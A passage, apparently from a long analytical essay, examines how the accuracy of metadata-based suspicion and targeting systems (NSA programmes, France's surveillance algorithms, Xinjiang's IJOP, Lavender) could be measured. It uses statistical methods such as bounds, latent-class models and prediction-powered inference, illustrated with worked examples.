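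The agency should test its routine reviewers in the same way, by mixing the files of cleared people into their daily work. A reviewer who wrongly confirms the flag on 14 of 20 such files is not providing a safeguard, however long each review takes. Adding these files would also make wrong flags less rare in the reviewers' work, which may help keep them alert.

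## Learning from what happens after a person is flagged

An audit depends on what reviewers can find in a file. Learning later what the person was actually doing seems a better test of a flag. Later outcomes are a better test in some fields, such as weather forecasting, where forecasters learn every day whether it rained, even when they predicted no rain, and their forecasts don't affect the weather.

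Outcomes can test a suspicion score only if the agency follows up everyone it flags, or a random sample of them, and records facts that the flag could not have caused. A bomb hidden in a flagged person's house is such a fact, but a decision to keep the person under surveillance is not, because the flag may be the only reason for it.

The best public records of follow-up come from systems that work differently from SKYNET and Lavender. Some traced contacts and others seem to have applied fixed rules, so their results don't measure a learned model's accuracy. But the records show what agencies counted as success and which cases they left out.

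### The FBI's count of Stellar Wind tips

Stellar Wind was a secret NSA surveillance programme that began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The *Joint IG Report on the PSP* (2009), a declassified review by US inspectors general, divides the programme's collection into three "baskets": the content of communications, telephone metadata and email metadata. Analysts used the metadata to trace contacts, a method known as call chaining, and the NSA passed some of the numbers they found to the FBI as tips, or "tippers".

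In 2004 the FBI general counsel's office examined a sample of the tips that agents had investigated. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA*, 1.2% of the tips from 2001 to 2004 had made a "significant contribution". A tip qualified if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist or develop an informant who might know about terrorists.

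The 1.2% figure, about one tip in 83, measures how often a tip was useful, which matters when agents' time is short. It is not the programme's precision. A useful tip could lead to an informant or a deportation on suspicion without identifying a terrorist, and a tip could be right about someone the FBI already knew and contribute nothing. The figure's margin of error depends on the sample size. If the office had examined 500 tips, for example, six would have been useful, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 2.6%.

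The office later reviewed all the leads from August 2004 to January 2006 and found that none had been useful to the FBI's counterterrorism work. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette describes these leads as coming from the programme's wiretapping component, so the two reviews may have covered different kinds of tip. The difference between 1.2% and zero may therefore not show a decline.

Officials offered two defences, both quoted in emptywheel's notes on the inspectors' findings. Hayden told the inspectors that the programme had helped to establish that terrorist cells were not embedded in the United States to the extent people had feared. A search that finds little can support that conclusion only if it would have found most of the cells that existed, and the FBI's count does not measure recall. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, said that it was very difficult to quantify an intelligence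 programme's effectiveness without "tagging" the leads it produced. He was right, but the FBI could have tagged the leads from the start.

The tips also affected how the FBI investigates people. The Justice Department created a new kind of inquiry, the assessment, which agents can open without specific facts pointing to a crime or threat. *Oversight Efforts of Opening and Conducting Assessments Should be Strengthened* (2026), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments from 2018 through 2024. About 14% of those in one category, Type I/II, became investigations. Comparing this figure with the 1.2% that produced useful results cannot show that leads have improved, because these assessments began with many kinds of leads and an investigation means only that the FBI still suspected something and decided to keep looking.

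### The Oversight Board's test of bulk phone records

The NSA also collected records of Americans' domestic phone calls in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. This program too relied on contact tracing, without a model that ranked the whole population.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the US executive branch, reviewed the programme with access to classified briefings. It published its report on 23 January 2014, according to its chairman's statement to Congress (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". Perez (2014) reports that the Board found one instance in seven years in which the programme helped to identify a terrorist, and that it believed investigators would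 have found him anyway.

That is a stricter test than the FBI's. A classifier could have perfect precision and still fail it if it flagged only people the police were about to arrest. It is also harder to apply, because the Board had to judge what would have happened without the programme, which nobody can observe. According to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, three of the Board's five members agreed with the report's conclusions, which also covered the programme's legality, and two disagreed.

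An evaluator should ask for precision and also for the Board's measure, which shows whether the correct matches were worth having.

### France's algorithms and their alerts

France has done the most to follow up every alert. A 2015 law allowed its intelligence services to run algorithms on phone and internet companies' connection data to detect signs of terrorism. The French Senate dates the first algorithm to October 2017 and the next two to October 2018.

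A 2021 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, sets out what happens to an alert:

1. An office under the prime minister, the GIC, runs the algorithm and receives the alert, which does not name anyone.
2. The GIC passes the alert to the intelligence service concerned.
3. The service asks the prime minister for permission to identify the person. The oversight commission, the CNCTR, gives an opinion first.
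4. The service carries out a *levée de doute*, a check meant to confirm or rule out the threat.

In 2020 the algorithms produced 1,739 alerts, or nearly five a day, and the services carried out the same number of checks. When every alert is checked, a service can calculate the algorithms' precision directly, provided that most checks reach a clear answer. The public doesn't have the data to do this, because the Assemblée nationale reported the number of checks without their results, explaining that defence secrecy made it difficult to show the results precisely.

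The number of alerts also doesn't show how many threats there are, because the services choose the settings partly to produce a manageable number of alerts. According to the government's report, summarised at a 2020 hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the services and the CNCTR went back and forth several times over the first algorithm because its settings had to yield neither too many alerts nor too few. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 94* (2025), the CNCTR's president, Vincent Mazauric, said his commission would question the need for an algorithm that produced only one alert every six months.

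Mazauric told deputies in September 2025 that the prime minister had authorised six algorithms and that five were running. Each compares a defined group of people with certain behavioural signals, which he could not describe further. Their parameters are set in advance, so they sound more like sets of rules than learned models, but the designs are secret and some may include learned parts.

Official assessments have been favourable, with reservations. The government told parliament in 2020 that the algorithms were of strong operational interest. That June, according to the Assemblée nationale, parliament's intelligence delegation called the first results encouraging but said the algorithms' effectiveness could still be improved. A parliamentary mission the same month favoured keeping them, but found that an algorithm using only telephone data was not precise or relevant enough for investigators.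 This is one of the few official judgements on how well phone metadata detects unknown suspects. The services wanted to add web page addresses, and a 2021 law allowed it. The Constitutional Council struck that provision down in June 2025, before the services had used it.

Parliament had made the technique permanent in 2021. In *Amendement n° 381*, Dumas, Acquaviva and colleagues objected that the government had not delivered a complete report on the trial, but the amendment failed. A 2024 law extended the algorithms, on a trial basis, to foreign interference and threats to national defence (CNCTR, 2025). Success against terrorism would not show that the algorithms can detect foreign agents, who probably behave differently.

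The CNCTR has access to the algorithms and the data they collect, so it could in principle check the results of the alerts. But its main task is to judge whether surveillance is lawful and proportionate, and Mazauric said it had 14 officers to handle about 100,000 surveillance requests a year.

### When detention counts as proof in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. According to a passage quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China Big Data Program Identifies Uyghurs for 'Arbitrary' Detention*, the platform "apparently flagged" these people, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to "political education" camps.

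The news agency AFP saw parts of the list and reported, in a story carried by Rappler, that the stated reason for detaining many of the people was simply that the platform had "flagged" them. According to Human Rights Watch, the "vast majority" had done something legal, such as phoning relatives abroad, having no fixed address or repeatedly switching off their phones. Only around 10% were in detention for terrorism or extremism. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the organisation of "stirring up trouble" and said its report was "not worth refuting".

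These reasons read like rules, each of which can trigger a flag, and they do not show that the IJOP learned from examples. One of them, frequent powering down, was also a SKYNET feature. A learned model can give such a feature a small weight and offset it with others, whereas a simple rule flags everyone who meets it.

The list shows how a detention prompted by a flag can be mistaken for evidence that the flag was correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform flags 1,000 people and officials detain 950 of them. A police chief who counts each detention as a confirmed threat will report that the platform is 95% accurate. But if the flag is the only reason recorded for 855 of the detentions, those detentions provide no evidence beyond the flag itself. At most, the other 95 files contain separate evidence, and someone would have to check its quality.

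The officials' evaluation could have supplied that evidence. To check, an outside body would need the files of people the officials released, which a list of detainees does not include. It would also need to know whether the officials would have detained the same people without seeing the flag. The 10% held for terrorism or extremism are not an estimate of precision either, because the same authorities applied those labels.

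### The people whose status nobody learns

An agency learns whether a classification was correct only for the people it acts on, and it chooses those people partly because of their scores. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose a system flags 1,000 people. The agency investigates 100, confirms that 20 are positives and clears 80. If none of the other 900 is a positive, the list contains 20 positives and its precision is 2%. If all 900 are positives, it contains 920 and its precision is 92%. The general formulas are:

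lowest possible precision = confirmed ÷ flagged

highest possible precision = (flagged − cleared) ÷ flagged

The gap between the two equals the share of flagged people whose status is still unknown, here 90 percentage points. More follow-up narrows the gap. The table shows this for a list on which 20% of the people investigated prove to be positives, however many are investigated.

| Investigated, of 1,000 | Confirmed | Cleared | Status unknown | Possible precision |
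|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 900 | 2% to 92% |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 10% to 60% |
| 900 | 180 | 720 | 100 | 18% to 28% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0 | 20% |

If the agency had chosen the first 100 people at random, the same 20 confirmations would give an estimate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. Without random choice, it would have to investigate roughly all of the remaining 900 people to learn as much. Agencies seldom choose at random, because they want to start with the most promising leads. If they can recognise these, the remaining 900 people will include a smaller share of positives, and 20% will be too high for the list as a whole. Statistical methods can narrow the range of possible values by assuming, for example, that the people investigated first are more likely to be positives.

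As in an audit, undecided cases widen the range. If the agency cleared only 30 of the 100 and could not decide about 50, the upper limit would rise from 92% to 97%.

The agency also learns outcomes for people below the threshold, but rarely. If someone commits an attack, it can look up his earlier score and learn whether the system missed him. These cases are valuable because the system did not select them. However, they include only people who went on to attack, so they leave out, for example, a courier who retires quietly.

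After an air strike, the agency may not learn the truth even about the people it acted against. Officials counting the results must then decide how to classify a person they know nothing about.

### How US forces counted the dead in Operation Haymaker

In October 2015 The Intercept published leaked military slides about Operation Haymaker, an American campaign against militants in northeastern Afghanistan. The slides covered January 2012 to February 2013. A strike that killed its intended target counted as a "jackpot". Anyone else who died was labeled EKIA, "enemy killed in action". According to PBS's *Whistleblower comes forward with documents*, they kept this label unless evidence emerged that they had not been an "unlawful enemy combatant".

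The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reports that air strikes had killed no more than 35 intended targets ("jackpots") by February 2013, while more than 200 people had been declared enemies killed in action (EKIA). Begley (2015) reports that drones and other aircraft killed 155 people in one five-month period. Of these, 19 were jackpots and the other 136, nearly nine in ten, were not the intended targets.

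Some of the 136 may have been fighters who were with the target, and some may have been his family or neighbours. Jackpots can also be wrong, but if all 19 were combatants and nothing is known about the rest, the share of combatants among the dead could be anywhere from 12% (19 of 155) to 100%. The EKIA label put the official count at the top of that range and left others to prove it wrong. That takes a great deal of work, and officials may still reject the result, as they did after the Takhar strike.

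The Haymaker slides count deaths in strikes on particular people, which does not measure a classifier's accuracy. The number of bystanders killed depends on the weapon, the place and the time of the attack, so an agency could identify every target correctly and still kill seven other people for each one. It could also choose the wrong man and kill only him, and the strike would count as a jackpot because he was its target.

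The documents contain data on what happens when officials label the unknown dead by default. If an agency checked a suspicion score against the "enemy killed in action" (EKIA) list, each person killed would count as confirming the score unless someone had made the effort to clear him.

### What the Israeli database implies about targeting

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on an Israeli intelligence database of 47,653 suspected militants. By May 2025, it listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead. Health authorities in Gaza had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named militants made up about 17% of the total. The news organisations concluded that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. The Israeli military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not specify which ones.

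This calculation counts a dead person as a civilian unless he matches a name in the database, which is nearly the reverse of the EKIA rule. It may miss fighters who joined during the war or whose deaths Israeli intelligence did not detect, and it may include people whom the database wrongly lists as militants. Still, it relies on the army's own records and is strong evidence that most of the people killed were not militants whom Israeli intelligence had identified by name and recorded as dead.

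It does not follow that 83% of Israel's targets were civilians, or that Lavender was right about 17% of the people it marked. The death toll includes bystanders as well as people killed in attacks on buildings and in ground fighting, where no one had scored them. Like the Haymaker figures, the database does not measure a classifier directly. Two invented cases with the same share of militants among the dead make the difference clear:

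- A target list is 90% correct. The army carries out 100 strikes from it, which kill all 100 targets and 430 civilian bystanders. Of the 530 dead, 90 are militants, or 17%.
- A target list is 17% correct. The army carries out 100 strikes, each of which kills only its target. Of the 100 dead, 17 are militants, again 17%.

The first army has a fairly accurate list and accepts very heavy civilian losses, while the second has a very inaccurate list and precise weapons. An outsider who knows only the share of militants among the dead cannot tell the two apart, so the database is not evidence for or against the 90% figure that officers gave for Lavender.

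Investigators could learn more by linking the records for each person. For each strike, they would need the intended target's name, his score at the time and his status according to evidence collected without reference to the score. Checking Lavender's marks against the database would not be enough if both drew on the same intelligence files, because a mistake in a file could appear in both.

### How outcomes distort the next model

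Errors in outcome labels do more harm when an agency uses those labels to retrain its model. A feedback loop can begin even if every label is correct.

Suppose two patterns of phone use, A and B, are equally suspicious. Each fits 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are positives. By luck, the agency starts with 12 known positives of type A and 8 of type B, so its model ranks type A higher. The agency can investigate 1,000 people a month, chooses all of them from type A and finds about 10 positives each time. After five months it knows of 62 positives of type A and still only 8 of type B. A model retrained on these labels will rate type A almost eight times as suspicious as type B. Analysts will think the system is working because they keep finding positives among the people it flags, and they won't discover that type B has just as many because they never investigate anyone of that type.

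Labelling by default makes this far worse. If officials detained everyone they investigated and recorded every detention as a positive, the agency would have 5,012 positives of type A and 8 of type B after five months. The model would then rate type A as more than 600 times as suspicious as type B. It would also do very well in a test on held-out detainees, since it would be predicting whom the agency detains.

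A similar loop could follow air strikes. People who die beside a target are often his relatives or neighbours, whose phones use the same towers and call some of the same numbers. If analysts used labels like EKIA as training data, the model would learn to treat living near a militant as a sign of being one, and would give other relatives higher scores. Strikes rarely produce labels that could correct this error, because the dead are seldom investigated and cleared. No public evidence shows that American forces trained a model on the Haymaker dead, or that Israel trained Lavender on people killed in its strikes. Colonel Yoav said that his unit used officers' feedback to improve its algorithm, which creates the same risk if the officers had seen the algorithm's scores before giving that feedback.

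An agency can detect the first kind of loop by dividing the number of positives it finds in each group by the number of investigations it carries out there. If it had carried out 900 investigations a month on type A and 100 on type B, over five months it would have expected about 45 positives from 4,500 investigations of type A and 5 from 500 of type B, a rate of 1% in both groups. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they would cast doubt on a model that rates type B as almost harmless. The agency should also keep some independently confirmed cases out of the training data permanently, so that it can test each new version on cases that earlier versions did not influence.

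### Records an operator would have to keep

These calculations are possible only if the operator keeps the right records from the first day. The most important record, which Mueller alluded to in his remark about tagging, is a reference number that stays with a lead from the first alert to the last decision.

| Record | Why an evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| Score, threshold, model version and date, saved before anyone acts | To test the system that produced the flag, not a later version |
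| A reference number for each lead, copied into every later file | To connect an arrest or strike to the flag that prompted it |
| Why staff chose a person for follow-up, and whether the choice was random | To know whether the results apply to the whole list |
| The sources consulted, and whether each was independent of the phone records | To separate new evidence from the flag itself |
| The result: confirmed, cleared, undecided or not followed up, with no default | To calculate the range of possible precision |
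| Whether the agency already knew of the person | To judge whether the flag made a difference |
| For each strike, the intended target and every person killed, with the evidence for each one's status | To separate wrong targets from harm to bystanders |
| Earlier scores of people whom the agency found by other means | To find misses and estimate recall |
| Which outcomes entered the training data | To detect feedback loops |

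Staff should add later corrections without deleting the original entry. If an inquiry clears a man three years after he was killed in a strike, the operator has to be able to find his score and the model that produced it, and then the other people that model flagged for similar reasons.

Keeping these records conflicts with protecting the people in them. The French bill of 2021 gave services 60 days to confirm a threat and required them to destroy immediately any data that had not revealed one. This protects people flagged by mistake, but it could erase the evidence of how often the system makes mistakes. The operator can delete the person's identity and phone records and still keep one line with the alert's number, date, algorithm version and the result of the check. At 1,739 alerts a year, those lines would fit in a small spreadsheet, and an oversight commission could calculate precision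 from them without learning anyone's name.

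## Estimating accuracy when the truth cannot be observed

Even an operator with perfect records does not know the status of people whom nobody investigated. Doctors face the same problem with diseases that no test detects with certainty, and statisticians have developed several ways to estimate a test's accuracy in such cases. Each relies on an assumption about the missing information. The methods that require the weakest assumptions give wide ranges, while those that give a single number depend on conditions that are hard to meet in metadata targeting.

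### Bounds

Bounds are the lowest and highest values that fit the data. An evaluator can start with no assumptions, add them one at a time and show how far each one narrows the range. The table shows this for the precision of the NSA's courier model, assuming the model flagged about 4,400 of 55 million phones.

| Assumption added | Possible precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| At most 1,000 of the phones belong to couriers | 0% to 23% |
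| At least 100 do, and the model flags between 10% and 90% of them | 0.2% to 20% |
| Exactly 1,000 do, and the model flags half of them | 11% |

The 23% is 1,000 ÷ 4,400, and it holds however good the model is. If there were at most 1,000 couriers, at least 77% of the flagged phones belonged to other people. A cap on the base rate is often the most useful assumption. *Confidence bounds for the sensitivity lack of a less specific diagnostic test* (2010) compares two medical tests without a reliable reference. It also finds that the answer depends on the highest prevalence one is willing to assume, although it derives some limits that do not need a cap.

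Bounds can also allow for mistakes in the reference standard. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, gives an example that can be illustrated with 1,000 people. A new test and a reference test are both positive for 450 people and both negative for 450. Only the new test is positive for another 50, and only the reference test is positive for the remaining 50. The reference test is known to classify correctly 90% of people who are truly positive and 90% of those who are truly negative. This implies that 500 people are truly positive, and that the reference test misses 50 of them and wrongly includes 50 others.

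- At best, the new test catches all 50 people the reference missed and repeats none of its false alarms. It then finds all 500 positives, and its recall is 100%.
- At worst, it catches none of the 50 and repeats every false alarm. Only 400 of its 500 positive results are right, and its recall is 80%.
- If the new test tends to miss the same people as the reference, it catches at most 25 of the 50, and the upper limit falls to 95%.
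- If it also tends to repeat the reference's false alarms, the upper limit falls to 90%.

Many evaluators would instead assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which gives a single estimate. Here that estimate is 100%, the highest value in the range.

Comparisons with laboratory PCR tests suggested that a rapid Covid-19 test missed 8.3% of infections in interim results and 15.4% in final ones. But PCR also misses infections, often because the swab picked up no virus, and a rapid test on a swab from the same place will usually miss them too. Assuming that PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, Obradović calculated that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections.

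Any agency can calculate bounds for a suspicion score without knowing its reviewers' exact error rates, by repeating the calculation for every plausible value and reporting the widest range. The bounds are wrong only if one of the added assumptions is wrong, and the agency can sometimes detect this from the data. For example, if it assumes that reviewers accept at least 30% of wrong matches, but they have accepted only 20% of all the files they saw, the assumption must be wrong. Even a range too wide to be useful shows that the agency needs new data or another assumption to narrow it.

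### People known to be negative

An evaluator who cannot find confirmed positives may still be able to find people who are almost certainly negative. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, describe an earlier suggestion to measure false alarms by testing a population in which the disease is rare. They estimated that 2.7% of people in a school district in the southern United States had tuberculosis. For a new skin test used there, this shortcut gave a false alarm rate of 1.7%, and their own more elaborate method gave 1.6%.

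Random members of the public are too easy a test for a suspicion score. The most informative negatives are people whose work produces patterns that look suspicious, such as journalists, aid workers, drivers and traders. An independent body could collect phone numbers from volunteers in each occupation, have the agency score them without telling it which numbers belong to volunteers, and publish the share flagged in each group.

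A test on one occupation can put an upper limit on the precision of the system's entire list. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system flags 50 of 1,000 long-distance drivers, or 5%, and that the country has 40,000 such drivers. The system then wrongly flags about 2,000 drivers nationwide, or between 1,500 and 2,600 after allowing for sampling error. If the list contains 4,400 people, its precision can be no higher than about 55%, even if everyone else on it is a courier.

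A few positives among the volunteers barely change the estimate. If ten of the 1,000 drivers were secretly couriers, the false alarm rate among the other 990 would be between 4.0% and 5.1%. Small groups are a bigger problem, because a system that flags none of 200 journalists could still have a false alarm rate of 1.5% for journalists. The test also fails if the volunteers are unrepresentative or if the system's builders learn their phone numbers and exempt them. For example, reporters who agree to take part may not be the ones who meet militants. A much higher flag rate in a new group of volunteers would suggest one of these two failures.

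Metadata targeting could meet these conditions more easily than those of the other methods here. The agency already has the records and needs only a list of numbers. Volunteers would have good reason to worry about giving their numbers to such a system, so the independent body should keep the list and release only totals. Neither the SKYNET slides nor the public accounts of Lavender report a flag rate for any such group. Ahmad Zaidan's high score shows that the courier model could flag a reporter, but not how often it flagged reporters.

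### Planted and later-revealed positives

Known negatives cannot be used to measure recall. To measure it, an agency could plant positives by asking trained staff to carry phones and behave like couriers for a few months. This would show whether the system can detect the behaviour the staff imitate, but real couriers may behave differently. Obradović notes a similar problem with PCR tests for Covid-19, which performed exceptionally well on samples prepared in a laboratory but still missed infections in patients. The laboratory samples always contained the virus, but swabs from infected patients sometimes did not. Planted couriers always leave the expected records, so testing on them would not show how often the system misses real couriers who leave their phones at home.

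It is better to wait for real positives. The agency saves each person's score, with the date and model version, before anyone learns more about that person. It gives a copy to an outside body so that nobody can change the scores. When someone later turns out to be a courier, the agency looks up his saved score. Doctors can check some tests for Alzheimer's disease this way, because a post-mortem examination can settle the diagnosis years after the test.

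The method works only if the later discoveries did not depend on phone records. Suppose that 40 couriers come to light in the two years after the freeze. Informants and captured documents expose 25, of whom the system had flagged 12, or 48%. Surveillance of phones already on a watch list exposes the other 15, of whom the system had flagged 14. Pooling all 40 gives a recall of 65%, but analysts may have put the 15 on the watch list because of the same habits that raised their scores. Only the 48% is a fair estimate, and with 25 cases its 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 69%. A large difference in recall between methods of discovery suggests that some discoveries were not independent of phone records.

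Reviewers also have to establish when each person became a courier, because a man recruited after the freeze should not be counted as one the system missed. Couriers exposed by informants may be easier to detect than those nobody exposes. An agency could meet the main condition for at least some cases, but it might need years to collect enough of them, and a system updated 15 times a day, like the one Colonel Yoav described, would have changed long before then.

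An agency can get some information sooner by comparing two ways of finding suspects. *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* covers the common case in medicine where doctors confirm a disease only in people with at least one positive test. Suppose an agency investigates everyone flagged by either a phone model or a network of informants. It confirms that 60 of the model's suspects and 40 of the informants' are couriers, including 30 flagged by both. The model's recall is then 1.5 times the informants', however many couriers both methods missed.

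To estimate recall, the agency has to assume that the model and the informants find couriers independently. The model flagged 30 of the 40 couriers whom the informants found, so its recall would be 75%. Since it correctly flagged 60 couriers overall, there would be 80 in all. But if careless couriers are easier for both the model and the informants to find, the two groups overlap more than they would by chance. The true number might be 120, which would make the model's recall 50%.

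### Latent-class models

Latent-class models extend this reasoning to sources that give false alarms as well as misses. The latent class is each person's true status, which nobody observes. The evaluator applies several imperfect sources to the same people, counts how often they agree, and solves for the error rates that would produce those counts.

With two sources and one population, there are too many unknowns. Each person is flagged by both sources, only the first, only the second, or neither. Because these four shares add up to 100%, they give only three independent equations, but there are five unknowns: the base rate, and a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each source. Hui and Walter added a second population with a different base rate. If the sources have the same error rates in both populations, this adds three equations but only one unknown, the second base rate, so the six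 equations can determine all six unknowns.

They applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

| Result | School district | Tuberculosis sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

The solution gave base rates of 2.7% and 71.7%. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%, with false alarm rates of 0.7% and 1.6%. The estimated miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in a separate study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proved by laboratory culture. The equations also have a second solution, in which sick and healthy people change places. The evaluator has to rule it out by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

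The calculation depends on the two tests making independent mistakes, which may not be true even in this example. Obradović cites a 1985 argument that the tests may tend to be wrong about the same people because both measure the body's reaction to tuberculin.

Two sources that use the same phone data are much more likely to make the same mistakes. In an invented example, a model and an analyst who rereads the phone records each have a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If their results were independent, both would flag 36% of positives and 1% of negatives. Because they look at the same records, both flag 48% of positives and 4% of negatives. An evaluator applies them to 1,000 contacts of known militants, 500 of whom are positives, and 1,000 other people, 100 of whom are positives. Among the contacts, both flag 260 people, each flags 90 alone and neither flags 560. Among the others,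 the corresponding counts are 84, 66 and 784. The table shows the results of solving the six equations with these counts.

| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of each source | 60% | 82% |
| False alarm rate of each source | 10% | 6% |
| Base rate among the contacts | 50% | 38% |
| Base rate among the others | 10% | 12% |
| Precision of the model among the others | 40% | 66% |

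Both sources look much more accurate than they are, because the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. If they shared every mistake, they would always agree, and the method would rate both as perfect. The wrong solution also reproduces the counts exactly, and because there are six equations and six unknowns, no data are left to check the fit.

Metadata targeting would also struggle to meet the other conditions. The populations need clearly different base rates. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of schistosomiasis in African livestock, the researchers planned to treat slaughtered and live animals as two populations, but the disease appeared about equally common in both, so they had to merge them and rely partly on prior estimates of accuracy. Militants' contacts and the general public probably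 do have different base rates, but a model based on phone metadata is also likely to have a higher false alarm rate among the contacts, which breaks the assumption that error rates are the same in both populations. Estimating a very low false alarm rate also requires large samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* uses the method to plan a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test and gives results for 80,000 samples.

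With three or more sources, one population can be enough. The usual method is the Dawid–Skene model, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes as a two-step calculation. The evaluator starts with rough error rates for each source and uses them to calculate each person's probability of being a positive, then uses those probabilities to recalculate the base rate and error rates. The evaluator repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

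The method gives more weight to better sources. Suppose the base rate is 10%, an informant has 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and two phone-based tools each have 60% recall and a 20% false alarm rate. Someone flagged only by the informant has a 31% chance of being a positive, while someone flagged by both tools but not by the informant has a 17% chance. A majority vote would rank the second person higher. However, if the two tools share mistakes, their agreement makes them look reliable and the informant look unreliable, so the method may give the least weight to the only independent source.

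Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 people taking five tests, four of which were related. Models that wrongly assumed independence gave biased estimates, and their stated ranges contained the true value too rarely. The researchers recommend allowing for shared errors even when it is unclear whether they exist, because doing so loses little precision. More data would not solve the problem. *AGORA* (2026), which combines the ratings of AI judges, proves that when the Dawid–Skene model does not match how quality varies, part of the model's error remains however many items the judges rate.

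Other recent work makes the method more useful when labels are disputed. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which combines AI systems that classify administrative texts, tests a version in which each text is either easy or hard and each reader's error rates differ between the two. This accounts for one common reason sources are wrong together, which is that some cases are hard for all of them. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies Hui and Walter's equations to a finished classifier, with high and low scorers as the two populations. An agency could use this to check whether its scores are calibrated, using two unreliable sources that do not rely on phone data, such as informants and captured documents. Each source's error rates would have to be the same for high and low scorers, which is doubtful if informants often accuse militants' friends, who may also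 have high scores.

The best protection is to know how each source works. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding in advance which tests are likely to share errors, for example because they measure the same substance in the blood. An evaluator can also add sources or groups until there are more equations than unknowns. Three sources in two groups give 14 equations for eight unknowns. If the solution predicts a different number of agreements between sources than was observed, an assumption has failed. A good fit is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because the model may have absorbed some of the shared errors.

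### A small random sample and many predictions

Carefully investigating a random sample avoids most of these assumptions, but it is expensive. Prediction-powered inference combines a small sample of this kind with a model's predictions for everyone. *PERRY* (2025) describes the estimate as an average of the predictions plus a correction from the labelled cases:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (true status − prediction) in the labelled sample

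Suppose a system has flagged 20,000 people, and a separate program reads all their files and estimates that 85% are positives. Investigators then determine the true status of 400 of them, chosen at random. The program predicted 84% positives in this sample, but the investigators find only 70%. Subtracting this 14-point overestimate from 85% gives an estimate of 71% for the whole list. The sample alone would give 70%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If the program's predictions are moderately good, the combined estimate has a margin of about 3.4 points, which investigators would otherwise need to check nearly 700 people to achieve.

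*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that the resulting confidence intervals are valid regardless of the model's quality. A bad model only makes the interval wider, and *PPI++* (2023) reduces that risk by giving poor predictions less weight. If the agency has to train the predicting model on the same scarce labels, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a way to use them for both training and estimation. In its experiments, this method gave narrower intervals than setting half of the labels aside for training.

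The method assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample and that their labels are correct. SKYNET's seven couriers were not a random sample, and nobody has shown that the labels in the reported audit of Lavender were correct.

The agency can also estimate recall by extending an audit's score-based sampling to the whole population and checking a larger share of the high scorers. In this invented example, it investigates 3,000 of a million people.

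| Score group | People | Investigated | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 180 |
| Lowest 90% | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 2,700 |

A simple random sample of 3,000 would have included about two positives instead of 52. If the system flags the highest 1%, the agency now has a good estimate of its precision, 5%. Its recall appears to be 74% (500 of 680), but could be as low as 15% if the lowest group contains 2,700 undetected positives. To show that this group contains no more than about 180, the agency would have to investigate about 15,000 people the system did not flag, nearly all of them innocent, and find no positives.

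*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka et al., 2025) presents a method that needs even fewer labels. It clusters cases by the scores that several classifiers give them, then uses a few labels to match the clusters to classes. In fields including healthcare and content moderation, with 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, it reduced the error in performance estimates by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labels alone. The method could help a hospital that has little time to check cases. It would be risky for an agency looking for couriers, because the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same population, 1,000 unlabelled phones would probably include no couriers, and the clearest clusters might be people who travel and people who do not.

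### Cash aid in Togo

Togo's cash aid programme, Novissi, shows what validation looks like when researchers can obtain the truth. The government launched it in April 2020 and later that year extended it to the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. Researchers used satellite images to identify these 100 cantons.

Aiken and colleagues checked the phone-based model against two surveys. In September 2020, interviewers questioned 8,915 phone users in the eligible areas by telephone. For an earlier survey, interviewers visited 6,171 households across the country in 2018 and 2019, and the researchers could match 4,171 of them to phone records. They tested the model on people whose data had not been used to train it and compared it with the other methods the government could have used.

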